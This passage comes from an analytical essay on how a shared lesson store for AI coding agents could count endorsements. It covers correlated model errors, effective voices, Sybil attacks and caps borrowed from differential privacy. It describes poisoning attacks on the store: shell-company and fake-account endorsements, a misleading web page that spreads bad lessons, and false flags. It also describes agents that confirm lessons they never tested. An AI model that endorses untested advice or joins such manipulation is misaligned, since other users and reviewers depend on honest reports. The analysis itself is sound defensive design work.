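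The gap in probability between copied and independent reports grows with the number of reports. For the five payroll endorsements, the probability would be 0.70 if four were copies and 0.986 if all five were independent. A rule that uses only the reports can't ignore copies without also ignoring real confirmation.

Similar wording can still be a useful clue to copying, since Bara's proof only rules out a method that is right in every case. Records of where each report came from would help more, but two documents with no recorded connection may both rely on a third. Contributors who get more weight for independent evidence also have a reason to hide what they copied.

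### What rereading one source can add

Counting all reports on one source as a single report would be a mistake in the other direction, because a second reader may notice something that the first one missed. But there is a limit. If E is the source and Y is any collection of reports produced from E alone, then

I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E).

However many agents summarize a document, their summaries together can't contain more information about the truth than the document does.

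Bara works out how quickly reports approach this limit when the question has a numerical answer. Suppose m agents read the same benchmark to learn how many seconds a service takes to respond. The benchmark is off by a random error with variance σ². Each agent then misreads it slightly, adding an error with variance ν². The variance of the agents' average is

σ² + ν²/m.

More readers can reduce the second term to almost nothing, but they can't reduce the first, because they all inherit the benchmark's own error. If the agents run the same model, they may also misread the benchmark in the same way. With a correlation of γ between their misreadings, the variance becomes

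σ² + γν² + (1 − γ)ν²/m,

which never falls below σ² + γν². The table shows the variance when σ² and ν² are both 1.

| Reports | One source, unrelated misreadings | One source, misreadings correlated at 0.7 | A separate source for each report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 1.03 | 1.71 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

With correlated misreadings, two agents with separate sources are more accurate than any number of agents that share one.

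### The effective number of voices

The same reasoning can convert any group of correlated agents into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose the errors of n agents each have variance v, and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of their sum has n terms equal to v and n(n − 1) terms equal to rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

v[1 + (n − 1)r]/n.

The average of k independent agents would have variance v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of voices:

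k = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 agents count as 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent voices. Ten such agents count as 2.7, so the other 990 add about 0.6 of a voice.

| Correlation | 5 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents | Upper limit, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 1,000.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
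| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The correlation r is between the agents' errors, not their answers. Agents that are always right always agree, and their agreement is no reason to discount them. Estimating r therefore requires a set of lessons whose truth or falsity has been established independently of the agents' answers.

The formula comes from survey sampling. It is exact for the variance of a plain average if all agents have the same variance and all pairs have the same correlation. Bara shows that it also measures the reports' full information exactly if their errors are normally distributed. Endorsements are yes-or-no votes, so neither result gives the probability that an endorsed lesson is right.

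The effective number of votes depends on what is being measured, even when the votes are the same. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models judge how pairs of sentences relate. The formula gave about two effective votes for right-or-wrong errors. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people when measured by how closely the models' answers matched the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when measured by the variety of its errors.

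### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested the theory with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave the revenue of one part of the business directly, a second as a percentage of the first, and a third as growth over the previous quarter. The memo never stated the total, so the model had to work it out. Bara also made each memo slightly wrong about the company's true revenue, so perfect arithmetic would still leave an error. To check that the model didn't already know the answers from training, Bara had it guess revenue from the company's name alone, and its guesses were useless.

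A program then combined the reports into an estimate and a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. One version treated all reports as independent. With one report per company, its range contained the true revenue in 94.0% of 300 cases. With 32 reports on the same memo, this fell to 26.3%. The estimates had become slightly more accurate, but the range had shrunk as if the reports were 32 separate pieces of evidence. The typical error was 5.5 times as large as the program calculated.

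A second version was given information on which reports shared a memo, and its range contained the truth in 85.0% to 94.0% of cases, however many reports there were.

Next, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos. With one memo, the version that assumed independence gave a range containing the truth in 40.0% of cases, compared with 86.0% for the version that accounted for the shared memo. With 16 memos, one for each report, both reached 92.7%. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared source, not the number of reports.

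Accounting for the shared memo didn't fully solve the problem, because the model tended to misread the same memo in similar ways, with a correlation of 0.719 between misreadings. Going from one report to 32 cut the variance of the average by only 18%, compared with the 65% expected if the misreadings had been unrelated. Once the program allowed for the correlation, its range contained the true value in 94.0% to 95.3% of cases. Bara tested this correction only after the simpler version proved inadequate, but estimated the correlation from 100 separate companies.

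The error in the memo and the shared misreadings together imply a correlation of about 0.81 between two reports on the same memo. By the formula, 32 such reports count as about 1.2 independent ones.

Bara also tested whether software could tell from the text how many memos a group of reports was based on. For each of 200 companies, Bara took four reports, based either on one memo or on four. Bara then used templates to replace each report's written explanation, making the four explanations either alike or different, without changing the estimates. A deduplicator converted the explanations into embeddings and grouped the similar ones.

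Changing the wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Going from one memo to four raised it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At a similarity threshold meant to balance wrong merges against wrong splits, the deduplicator merged 62% of similarly worded pairs from different memos and separated 85% of differently worded pairs from the same memo. No threshold brought the higher of these two error rates below 85%. FoolsGold and clone-robust weighting would face the same difficulty with lessons, since both start from measures of similarity.

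The templates were deliberately artificial, so this test shows that a deduplicator can fail badly but not how often it would fail in practice. All the memos were synthetic and of one kind, and a single small model produced all the main results. Bara tried a larger model but couldn't get independent repeated answers from it because it had no randomness setting. Much of the small model's error came from unreliable arithmetic, which may not resemble the mistakes agents make about software. The figure of 0.719 could therefore be quite different for lessons.

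### How often different models make the same mistake

Asking for endorsements from agents that run different models reduces shared misreadings only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Many studies since 2025 have found that different models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

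*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a more extreme result from a test of legal knowledge. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 voices, and no number of similar models could count as more than about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.79.

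Correlations can be higher still when the answer is a number. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Correlation between numerical errors is a different measure from correlation between right-or-wrong errors, so comparisons are safer within a study than between studies.

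More capable models don't seem to solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, well above the smaller open models in the study. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 1.41 voices. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

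### Would endorsers from different families help?

A store could require endorsers to use models from different families (groups of related models from one developer). Some studies measured how much the correlation falls when models come from different families.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) did this for reasoning problems and measured the correlation between repeated answers from one model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on a mixture of benchmark questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used rough numerical estimates to compare one model with itself and with other models, though not specifically with models from other families.

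The table applies the formula to five endorsers, using the correlations from each study.

| Study | Correlation, same model or family | Five endorsers count as | Correlation, different families or models | Five endorsers count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | 0.91 (same model) | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.5 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.68 (same model) | 1.3 | 0.47 | 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 (same family) | 1.6 | 0.34 | 2.1 |
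| Chen | 0.53 (same family) | 1.6 | 0.46 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 (same family) | 1.9 | 0.42 | 1.9 |

Requiring five model families instead of one would add somewhere between nothing and about half a voice. Among the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, it made no difference whether the models came from different companies.

Mixing strong and weak models did more for independence. The errors of leading models and smaller open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But a larger effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions, because weak models are also wrong more often. On the main test, a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed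 group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

A family rule would also delay good lessons. If the five members who hit the payroll bug all use Claude, a correct fix could wait months for someone with another model to need it. The rule is easy to evade too, because an endorsement doesn't prove which model produced it, and anyone can rent models from several companies.

All these studies asked models for judgments, but an agent using a lesson store can often test a fix by running it. If 1,000 copies of one model try a fix in 1,000 different codebases, their 1,000 observations may be much less correlated than their judgments would be if they only read the lesson. Asking endorsers for separate observations therefore seems more useful than asking for endorsements from different models, although the copies could still misinterpret their results in the same way.

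### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

A store that waits for five endorsements and no objections relies on unanimous agreement, which is usually weaker evidence than it looks. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

The effective number of voices can't predict how often all the agents are wrong together, because it depends only on the correlation between pairs. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and every pair has a correlation of zero. The formula counts them as three voices. If they are fully independent, all three are wrong one time in eight. But the pairs would also have zero correlation if the number of wrong agents were always odd, and then all three would be wrong one time in four. The same is true if the number is always even, in which case all three are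 never wrong together.

Chen proved that pairwise correlations can't determine how often a whole group fails and then measured the effect in 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, so the true gap could be considerably larger or smaller.

Agents can agree on a wrong answer because they share a source. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents that are each normally wrong 20% of the time. In one case out of ten, they all receive misleading evidence, and each is then wrong 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. If the misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time, the figure rises to 24%.

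Which lessons a reviewer should check first therefore depends on the kind of misleading evidence. Checking close votes first is the best policy for the weaker kind. With the stronger kind, if the reviewer can check about a quarter of the cases, starting with the unanimous ones leaves 6.73% of verdicts wrong, compared with 9.41% for choosing at random and 9.98% for starting with close votes. These are exact results for an invented model, and a store would have to estimate its own error rates. But a store that never rechecks its most widely endorsed lessons could miss the mistakes that reach the most agents.

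### How a lesson confirms itself

Agents that share a lesson store usually read a lesson before they endorse it, so the lesson affects what they do and therefore what they report.

The value of a confirmation depends on how much more likely an agent is to give it when the lesson is right than when it is wrong. Suppose agents confirm a correct lesson 95% of the time. If a wrong lesson usually causes a visible failure, they might confirm it 10% of the time. One confirmation then multiplies the odds that the lesson is right by 9.5, so a lesson that started at 50% rises to 90%. But if the failure is hard to see, as with a package that quietly leaks passwords, agents might confirm the wrong lesson 90% of the time. Each confirmation then multiplies the odds by only 1.06, and five raise the probability from 50% to 57%, even if every agent runs its own test. With the same five confirmations, cq would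 raise the lesson's confidence from 0.5 to 1.0.

Some wrong lessons persist because agents that follow them never test them. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a call to an interface always fails with a certain setting. The agent avoids the call from then on and never finds out that it works. In a pooled store, every agent that reads the warning would avoid the call too. If those agents complete their tasks another way, they may then confirm the lesson without having tested it.

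Visible scores add a feedback loop. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, repeated a well-known experiment on music charts with agents from 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 new songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some groups, agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The counts started at zero in every group, but groups of the same model ended up with quite different favorites.

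When the list also put the most recommended songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did, for all 13 models. In the original experiment with people, popularity moved back toward the songs' real appeal in 15 of 16 groups, but agents showed no consistent correction. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 was close to the human level, but following the crowd less didn't ensure that a group recovered from a bad start. The two experiments also differed in several ways, including that the people listened to music and the agents read lyrics.

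Agents can follow a crowd even when a question, unlike the choice of a song, has a correct answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the opinions of five others before it answered. Most models held up when one or two of the five argued for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three did. These were mostly older models, and the misleading agents were lying on purpose, but agents that read a lesson in cq also see its confidence score before they form their own view. Hiding the score until an agent has tried the lesson would remove part of this influence, though the ranking would still favor lessons that took an early lead.

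A wrong lesson can also produce new lessons that seem to support it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". An agent follows a faulty rule from its memory, and the record of its work shows actions that fit the rule. When the agent later extracts advice from that record, it may write the same faulty rule in new words, and this new version remains even if the original is deleted.

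In a pooled store, the new version could come from another member and look like an independent discovery. A reviewer who counts independent sources, as in Wilson's design, might then count two sources.

Wang and colleagues tested a memory that keeps records of past work and writes fresh advice for each task, then discards the advice. It beat a memory of stored rules in all nine combinations of model and benchmark they tried. The advantage may come partly from fitting the advice to each task, so the result doesn't show how much damage error reproduction does. A pooled store couldn't easily copy the design, since full work records are long and may contain a company's private code.

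Another approach is to require independent work before a lesson enters the store. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, had two different models each carry out a task twice without seeing the other's work. A third model compared the four attempts and proposed lessons, and the first two had to approve each one. On customer-service tasks, 5% of the stored lessons endorsed a mistake the agent had made. The rate was 22% when one agent wrote lessons from its own one attempt, and 11% when one model made all four attempts and compared them. The method changed several things at once, so using different models may explain only part of the improvement. The two models also rejected 18% of the correct lessons. Nobody reran the task to test a lesson before storing it.

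A simpler method is for the server to use information it already has to check whether an identity had retrieved a lesson, or a similar one, before proposing or confirming it. An agent that found the fix without retrieving it probably discovered it independently, while one that retrieved it first has at best tested someone else's discovery. The server can't detect that two agents read the same forum post, or that a lesson reached an agent through a colleague's account. But it could still count the two cases separately, whereas cq keeps a single count of confirmations.

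## Should one voice be an agent instance, an account, a person or an organization?

A developer at a bank signs in to a lesson store and creates access keys for three agents, which all confirm the same lesson. The store could count three voices, because three agent instances tried the advice, or one, because all three belong to one person with one account. If the developer's colleagues have already confirmed the lesson, the store could add no new voices, because it has already counted the bank.

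The table compares the four units.

| | Agent instance | Account | Person | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How one party gets more of them | Starts more copies | Registers again, for cents | Recruits or pays people | Registers shell companies |
| How independent their errors are | Copies share a model and instructions | One owner's accounts share software and habits | Colleagues share software and a network | Software and staff differ, but models and web sources often don't |
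| Who answers for a bad lesson | Nobody, unless the store knows the operator | Whoever holds the account, perhaps anonymously | A named person | A company, if it has a reputation to lose |
| What one compromise gives an attacker | One voice, or thousands if the attacker can start more copies | One voice | One voice | The whole organization's voice, if any employee's agent can use it |
| Who gains influence | Whoever runs the most agents | Whoever opens the most accounts | Large employers | Small companies and owners of shells |
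| Who loses influence | People with one agent | Teams that share an account | Small companies | Large companies and people without one |

No unit does best on every row. Counting by the units that are hard to create in large numbers also hides the most information about what happened when agents tried the advice.

### The best case for each unit

Only agent instances use the lessons and see the error messages, and a large number of runs can reveal a problem that a few would miss. If a fix fails once in every 100 uses, three agents that each try it once have about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. With 800 agents the chance is 99.97%, if their runs are independent. A store that kept only one result per company would lose this information. But an attacker can send 800 confirmations without running anything, so the number of instances is useful evidence when it comes from an operator the store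 already trusts and almost no evidence when it comes from a stranger.

Accounts are a practical unit because every request arrives with a key that belongs to one. The store can count accounts, suspend them and judge them by their record without asking for anyone's name or employer. But an account corresponds only roughly to a person, since one person may have several accounts and a team may share one.

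Counting people gives everyone an equal vote, which is most intuitive when a group is deciding what it wants, such as which lessons the store should refuse to publish. Equal votes make less sense for questions of fact, such as whether an interface returns a success code after a failed request, because a person who has tested it on 50 systems knows more about it than one who has tested it once. They also favor big employers. A company with 10,000 developers would have 10,000 votes, even if they all worked behind the same misconfigured network.

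Organizations are harder to create than accounts, and most have something to lose. A company with customers, a website and a legal address can't easily vanish after promoting a bad lesson. It can also find out which of its agents learned the lesson, withdraw their endorsements and fix the cause, which a stranger with an anonymous account has no reason to do. Separate companies also tend to have separate codebases and networks, so a fault at one is unlikely to affect the others.

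### What cq asks of organizations

Wilson writes that "accountability flows through deploying organizations and the people within them". In this view, agents are only tools that people use to propose, confirm and read lessons.

An organization's accountability is limited. Wilson proposes an agreement in which contributors promise that a lesson is their own work and contains no personal information, and consent to the store recording where it came from. It also says they aren't liable for what happens when an agent follows their advice. Wilson compares them to people who answer questions on Stack Overflow, who don't have to pay when somebody copies their code into a product that then fails. This is sensible, because few companies would share lessons if each one could lead to a lawsuit. But an organization then mainly risks its reputation and its privileges in the store, which matter to a known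 company but not to a shell company that exists to promote one lesson.

The design also treats the number of organizations confirming a lesson as a signal of diversity. Wilson's sample lesson has 847 confirmations from 312 organizations, an average of 2.7 each. The same reasoning is behind the suggestion that three confirmations from three organizations could outweigh 800 from two.

Whether they should depends on how often colleagues' agents make the same mistake. Let w be the correlation between the errors of two agents at the same organization, and b the correlation between agents at different ones. By the formula for the effective number of voices, three agents at three organizations count as

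3/(1 + 2b),

and 800 agents split evenly between two organizations count as

800/(1 + 399w + 400b).

If organizations make entirely separate mistakes, b is zero, and the three agents count for more only when w is above 0.67. If b is 0.3, perhaps because everyone uses similar models, w has to be above 0.77.

Correlations that high are plausible for some lessons. Suppose both companies route their traffic through a proxy, a machine that sits between their agents and the internet, and each proxy replaces error codes with success codes. All 800 agents would then wrongly report that a public interface returns success codes when it fails. Three agents on three ordinary networks would provide much better evidence. But for a lesson about how a programming language sorts dates, 800 runs in different codebases could easily be better evidence than three, and would be far more likely to expose a fix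 that fails once in 100 uses. Wilson says only that the three confirmations "might" deserve more confidence, and that caution seems right. A store should therefore keep both numbers, as the sample lesson does.

### Where counting organizations goes wrong

Shell companies can inflate a count of registered organizations for £50 each, but the count is misleading even without them. A large corporate group could get 50 voices for 50 legally separate subsidiaries that share one software team, while a university with dozens of laboratories that share almost nothing could get only one because it is a single legal entity.

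What counts as one voice is unclear even inside an ordinary company. In one of Wilson's examples, 12 agents across four teams confirm that an internal service needs a longer timeout. That could count as 12 voices, four or one. The teams may have learned it separately, but they all depend on the same service. If that service has a fault no other company shares, all four teams will draw the same wrong conclusion about services in general.

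Equal votes for organizations also ignore size. A bank with 800 agents and a hobbyist who has registered a one-person company would each have one voice. This loses little information if the bank's agents all make the same mistakes, but a lot if they work on hundreds of unrelated systems.

If a store counted only organizations, confirmations from people without one would have no weight. The store could instead treat each of these people as an organization of one, but an attacker would then open personal accounts instead of setting up shell companies, and the cost of a voice would fall from £50 to the price of a phone verification.

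Even when all the organizations are real and honest, so that none of these problems arises, the count can be badly wrong. Suppose an attacker publishes a misleading web page, agents at 100 companies read it, and agents at ten of them adopt its advice and endorse the matching lesson. The lesson then has endorsements from ten verified organizations, although the attacker created no false identities. All ten endorsements have the same evidence root, and counting agents, accounts or people instead of organizations would not reveal this.

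### How privacy researchers chose a unit

Researchers in differential privacy have faced nearly the same question. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics without revealing much about anyone in the data, usually by adding random noise to each result. It guarantees that adding or removing one unit's data changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, so the guarantee has no meaning until someone defines the unit. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy and requires more noise.

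The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) shows why the choice of unit matters, using the example of a coffee stand that sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is one purchase, the stand needs only enough noise to hide a single latte. With ε set to 1, the published total would typically be off by about one, so anyone who knew about the other 22 purchases could tell that this customer had bought about 610. If the unit is one customer, the stand needs far more noise, enough to hide everything that customer bought.

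Noise of about 610 would make a total of 632 useless, so the stand would limit how many purchases it counts per customer. With a limit of ten, the typical noise would fall to ten, but the stand would count at most 32 lattes because it would ignore 600 of the 610. A loose limit makes the result noisy, while a strict one makes it too low, which statisticians call bias.

Amin, Kulesza and colleagues (2019), in *Bounding User Contributions*, worked out the best limit when the goal is to estimate a total. Let xᵢ be the amount that user i contributes and T the most that the system will count from anyone. The expected error is at most

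T/ε + Σ max(0, xᵢ − T).

The first term is the noise, and the second is everything above the limit, which the system throws away. Suppose 1,000 operators made 3,230 confirmations in a month. One made 800, nine made 50 each, and 990 made two each. With ε at 0.2, the error depends on the limit as follows.

| Limit per operator | Noise | Confirmations lost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,230 | 2,235 |
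| 2 | 10 | 1,230 | 1,240 |
| 50 | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 800 | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |

A limit of 50 is best. Amin and colleagues proved that the best limit equals the contribution of the user ranked 1/ε (rounded up) from the top, which here is the fifth largest. They also tested common rules of thumb on 20 million film ratings from 138,000 people. Setting the limit at the median user's contribution, or at the 95th percentile, worked well only for particular values of ε.

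Even the best limit leaves some error that collecting more data doesn't remove. Northeastern University's *A Bias-Variance-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* summarizes a more general proof that no method can have low bias, low noise and strong privacy for all kinds of data.

A lesson store doesn't have to add noise, but setting its limit involves a similar tradeoff. The limit T is also the most that one operator can move the count, and the second term is the genuine experience left out of the count. If the store's designers consider each extra vote for one operator five times as bad as losing one honest confirmation, they should minimize 5T plus the confirmations lost. This is the sum in the table, so they should also choose 50. That limit applies to a month's confirmations across the whole store. The limit for a single lesson should be much smaller, because five endorsements can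 decide the outcome.

### What the comparison with privacy leaves out

Privacy engineers would usually prefer to protect people, but they have to work with accounts. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that protecting each person exactly would require a dataset that correctly links every record to a real individual, which essentially never exists. In practice, the privacy guarantee covers user IDs. An expert interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025), which proposes a privacy label for products, complained about companies that say they protect each user when they protect each device. Similarly, "12 users confirmed this" in a lesson store may mean that 12 access keys did.

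Ponomareva and colleagues don't think a person having several accounts ruins the privacy guarantee. If somebody has two accounts, each with an ε of 1, the person's effective ε is about 2, which is weaker but still offers some protection. Vote limits add up in the same way, so if each account is limited to T votes, a person with g accounts can move the count by gT.

Someone who opens 1,000 accounts in a private dataset only weakens their own protection, so g is usually small. In a lesson store, opening extra accounts gives a person extra votes, so g will be as large as that person can make it. Gradual weakening as g grows is therefore reassuring only for the private dataset.

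Larger units also make privacy protection harder. Hospitals that pool patient records may want protection for each hospital as a whole. Ponomareva and colleagues say that training a language model with such protection typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. It is fairly easy to find that many users but may be impossible to find that many hospitals. A lesson store would run short of organizations in the same way. If the five members who fixed the payroll bug were three freelancers and two employees of one company, a rule that required five organizations might never approve the fix.

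A lesson store can apply several limits, each with its own unit, instead of choosing one unit. In *DPolicy*, Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for privacy, checking each release of data against several limits at once. They argue that a narrow unit can give a false sense of security if its assumptions are wrong, and that a set of limits can provide guarantees that no single unit can.

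### One lesson, counted five ways

Suppose a lesson recommends a paid service that converts payroll files. The service works, so honest agents have confirmed the lesson. The vendor has also secretly confirmed it through 12 accounts belonging to two shell companies. The goal is to measure how widely the advice has proved useful.

Nested caps limit each account first and then each organization. In this example, an account counts at most once, however many agents it runs, and an organization counts at most three times. Accounts with no organization share a single cap of three. A group like this, with a common origin and a limit on its combined votes, is an identity pool. With eₐ endorsements from account a, an account limit of c and an organization limit of C, the total is

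V = Σ min(C, Σ min(c, eₐ)),

where the inner sum runs over the accounts in one organization and the outer sum runs over the organizations. Here c is 1 and C is 3.

| Endorser | Instances | Accounts | People | Organizations | Nested caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 800 | 8 | 40 | 1 | 3 |
| Consulting firm | 30 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Four freelancers | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Vendor | 12 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
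| **Total** | 846 | 29 | 55 | 4 | 15 |
| **Vendor's share** | 1.4% | 41.4% | 1.8% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| **Vendor's share after adding 1,000 accounts with one agent each** | 54.8% | 98.3% | 1.8% | 50.0% | 59.9% |

Counting instances limits the vendor's influence only until it starts more agents. Counting accounts fails once the vendor spends $260 on American phone verifications. Counting people gives the best result, but this assumes, optimistically, that the store can recognize one person behind 1,012 accounts and that the vendor doesn't pay anyone to help.

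Nested caps limit the vendor much better than counting accounts alone. The vendor gains nothing by adding accounts to the shell companies, which have already reached their caps, so it has to put the 1,000 new accounts in the pool for people without an organization. There they take almost all of the pool's three votes and leave the four freelancers with about a hundredth of a vote between them. The vendor can't gain more than those three votes from the pool, whereas without the pool's cap each new account would add a full vote.

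Counting only organizations would have kept the vendor at 50%, so the pool makes the result worse during this attack. But the pool gives the freelancers a fifth of the total instead of nothing when nobody floods it. A store that expects constant attacks might reasonably lower the pool's cap.

A low cap on votes per organization is better against shell companies. A shell company costs £50 to register whether it gets one vote or three, so raising the cap from one to three cuts the registration cost of a false vote from £50 to about £17. A higher cap also helps shell companies more than small honest ones, because a shell will always open enough accounts to reach the cap, while a real company may have only one.

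The main advantage of a higher cap is that one stolen account does less damage. If the bank has a single vote and any of its agents can cast it, a thief with one key controls a quarter of the organization count. Under nested caps, the same key controls only one of the bank's three possible votes. If the other seven accounts have also endorsed the lesson and all eight share the three votes equally, the stolen account counts for three-eighths of a vote.

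That last condition depends on what the store does with endorsements above a cap. NIST mentions two simple ways to limit contributions, keeping the first few or keeping a random few. Keeping the first few would be a mistake here, because a thief who acted quickly could fill the bank's allowance before its honest accounts had voted. Sharing the allowance avoids this problem. *Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (Rameshwar and Tandon, 2025) describes a similar method for private averages. It keeps all of a very active user's records but narrows the range each one can take, which limits the user's total influence. Setting the ranges requires only the number of records from each user, not what the records contain.

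None of the five columns shows how the honest endorsers learned about the service. If they all found it in the vendor's blog post and never compared it with a free alternative, the nine honest votes show that the service works but provide very little evidence about whether it is the best choice.

### Who gets charged for an endorsement

A cap needs rules for whose endorsements it covers and when they count against it. Contractors make it hard to decide whose endorsement is whose. Suppose a freelancer's agent fixes a bug in a bank's code from the freelancer's own account. The endorsement could belong to the freelancer, the bank or both. If the store credits such endorsements to the client, a freelancer with six clients can speak for six organizations.

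The safest rule would count the endorsement against the cap of everyone involved, but this makes the caps much harder to apply. *It's My Data Too* (2025) studies the same difficulty with emails, which belong to both sender and recipient. Keeping as many records as possible under a cap is trivial when each record has one owner, but NP-hard when records have several, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly. A store could accept an approximate answer, since a lesson with five endorsements rarely needs an optimal one.

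The scope of a cap matters as much as its size. In an example from *Differentially Private Ad Conversion Measurement* (2024), a limit of two ads per user-advertiser pair removes one advertiser's sales from the data, while the same limit per user across all advertisers removes every sale. In a lesson store, a cap on each lesson stops one organization from dominating that lesson but lets it vote on every other. A cap across the whole store would stop an attacker from reusing the same accounts on hundreds of lessons, but it would also stop the most active honest members from voting once they reached it.

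A monthly cap is a compromise, but NIST warns that limits that reset are much weaker than total limits. Under a cap of ten endorsements a month, a patient attacker can still make 120 in a year.

Caps on people or organizations also require the store to keep more information about its members. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) describes a conflict between two kinds of privacy, because limiting how much each person contributes requires the data holder to keep identifying details that it could otherwise delete. A store with organization caps has to record who works where, which would make a stolen list of endorsements even more revealing.

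### Different units for proposing, endorsing and reporting

A store doesn't have to use the same unit for every action, because mistakes don't cost the same in each case.

A new lesson needs only one good observation, so any agent instance should be able to propose one, and there is no need to count voices at that stage. Reviewers do need protection from floods of proposals and someone to ask when a lesson turns out to be wrong, so volume limits should apply per operator, and the operator should be responsible for the content. An operator could avoid limits on instances or accounts by creating more of them.

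Contributors gain the most from multiplying identities when they endorse lessons, because the store adds endorsements up. Endorsements therefore need the strictest count, such as nested caps on organizations, with the number of separate runs recorded alongside. An organization's endorsement of its own lesson shouldn't count. Wilson already bars reviewers from approving their own contributions, and the same rule should apply to endorsements because a contributor's opinion of the lesson is part of the proposal.

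Reports of harm need a much looser rule, at least for deciding whether to check them. Suppose checking a report takes $5 of a reviewer's time, and a lesson that leaks passwords would cost its users $2,000. Checking is worthwhile if the report has more than a 0.25% chance of being right. One report from an unknown account can easily meet that standard, so it would be reckless to wait for a second organization to notice the leak.

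Organizations would also be a bad unit for reports because an employee may need to report a lesson that their own employer promotes. If only organizations could file reports, that employee could not warn the other members. Reports should therefore come from people or accounts, and the store should be able to keep the reporter's name from the employer.

How the store responds to a report should depend on who agrees with the report. If one report could hide a lesson, an attacker with a single account could hide any lesson in the store. One report should start a review and perhaps add a visible warning. Hiding the lesson should require a reviewer's decision or reports from several independent organizations. In cq, five false accounts can already bury a lesson with flags before any human looks at it.

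An attacker could still waste reviewers' time. If each report takes five minutes to check, 1,000 false reports, each about a different lesson, would take 83 hours. The store can combine reports about the same lesson into one review and limit how many unresolved reports each account may have. It can also give priority to accounts whose earlier reports were correct. Reviewers should still reserve a small share of their time for reports from new accounts, since the first person to notice a leak may never have reported anything.

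## Can a counting rule remove the gain from extra identities?

Whichever unit a store counts, somebody can get more of it by starting agents, buying phone verifications or registering shell companies. The store could accept this and look for a rule for counting endorsements that gives extra identities no advantage. Such a rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gets a better result by using several identities than by using one. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, review what these rules can achieve, and the results for voting are discouraging.

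### Why a false-name-proof vote can't respond to numbers

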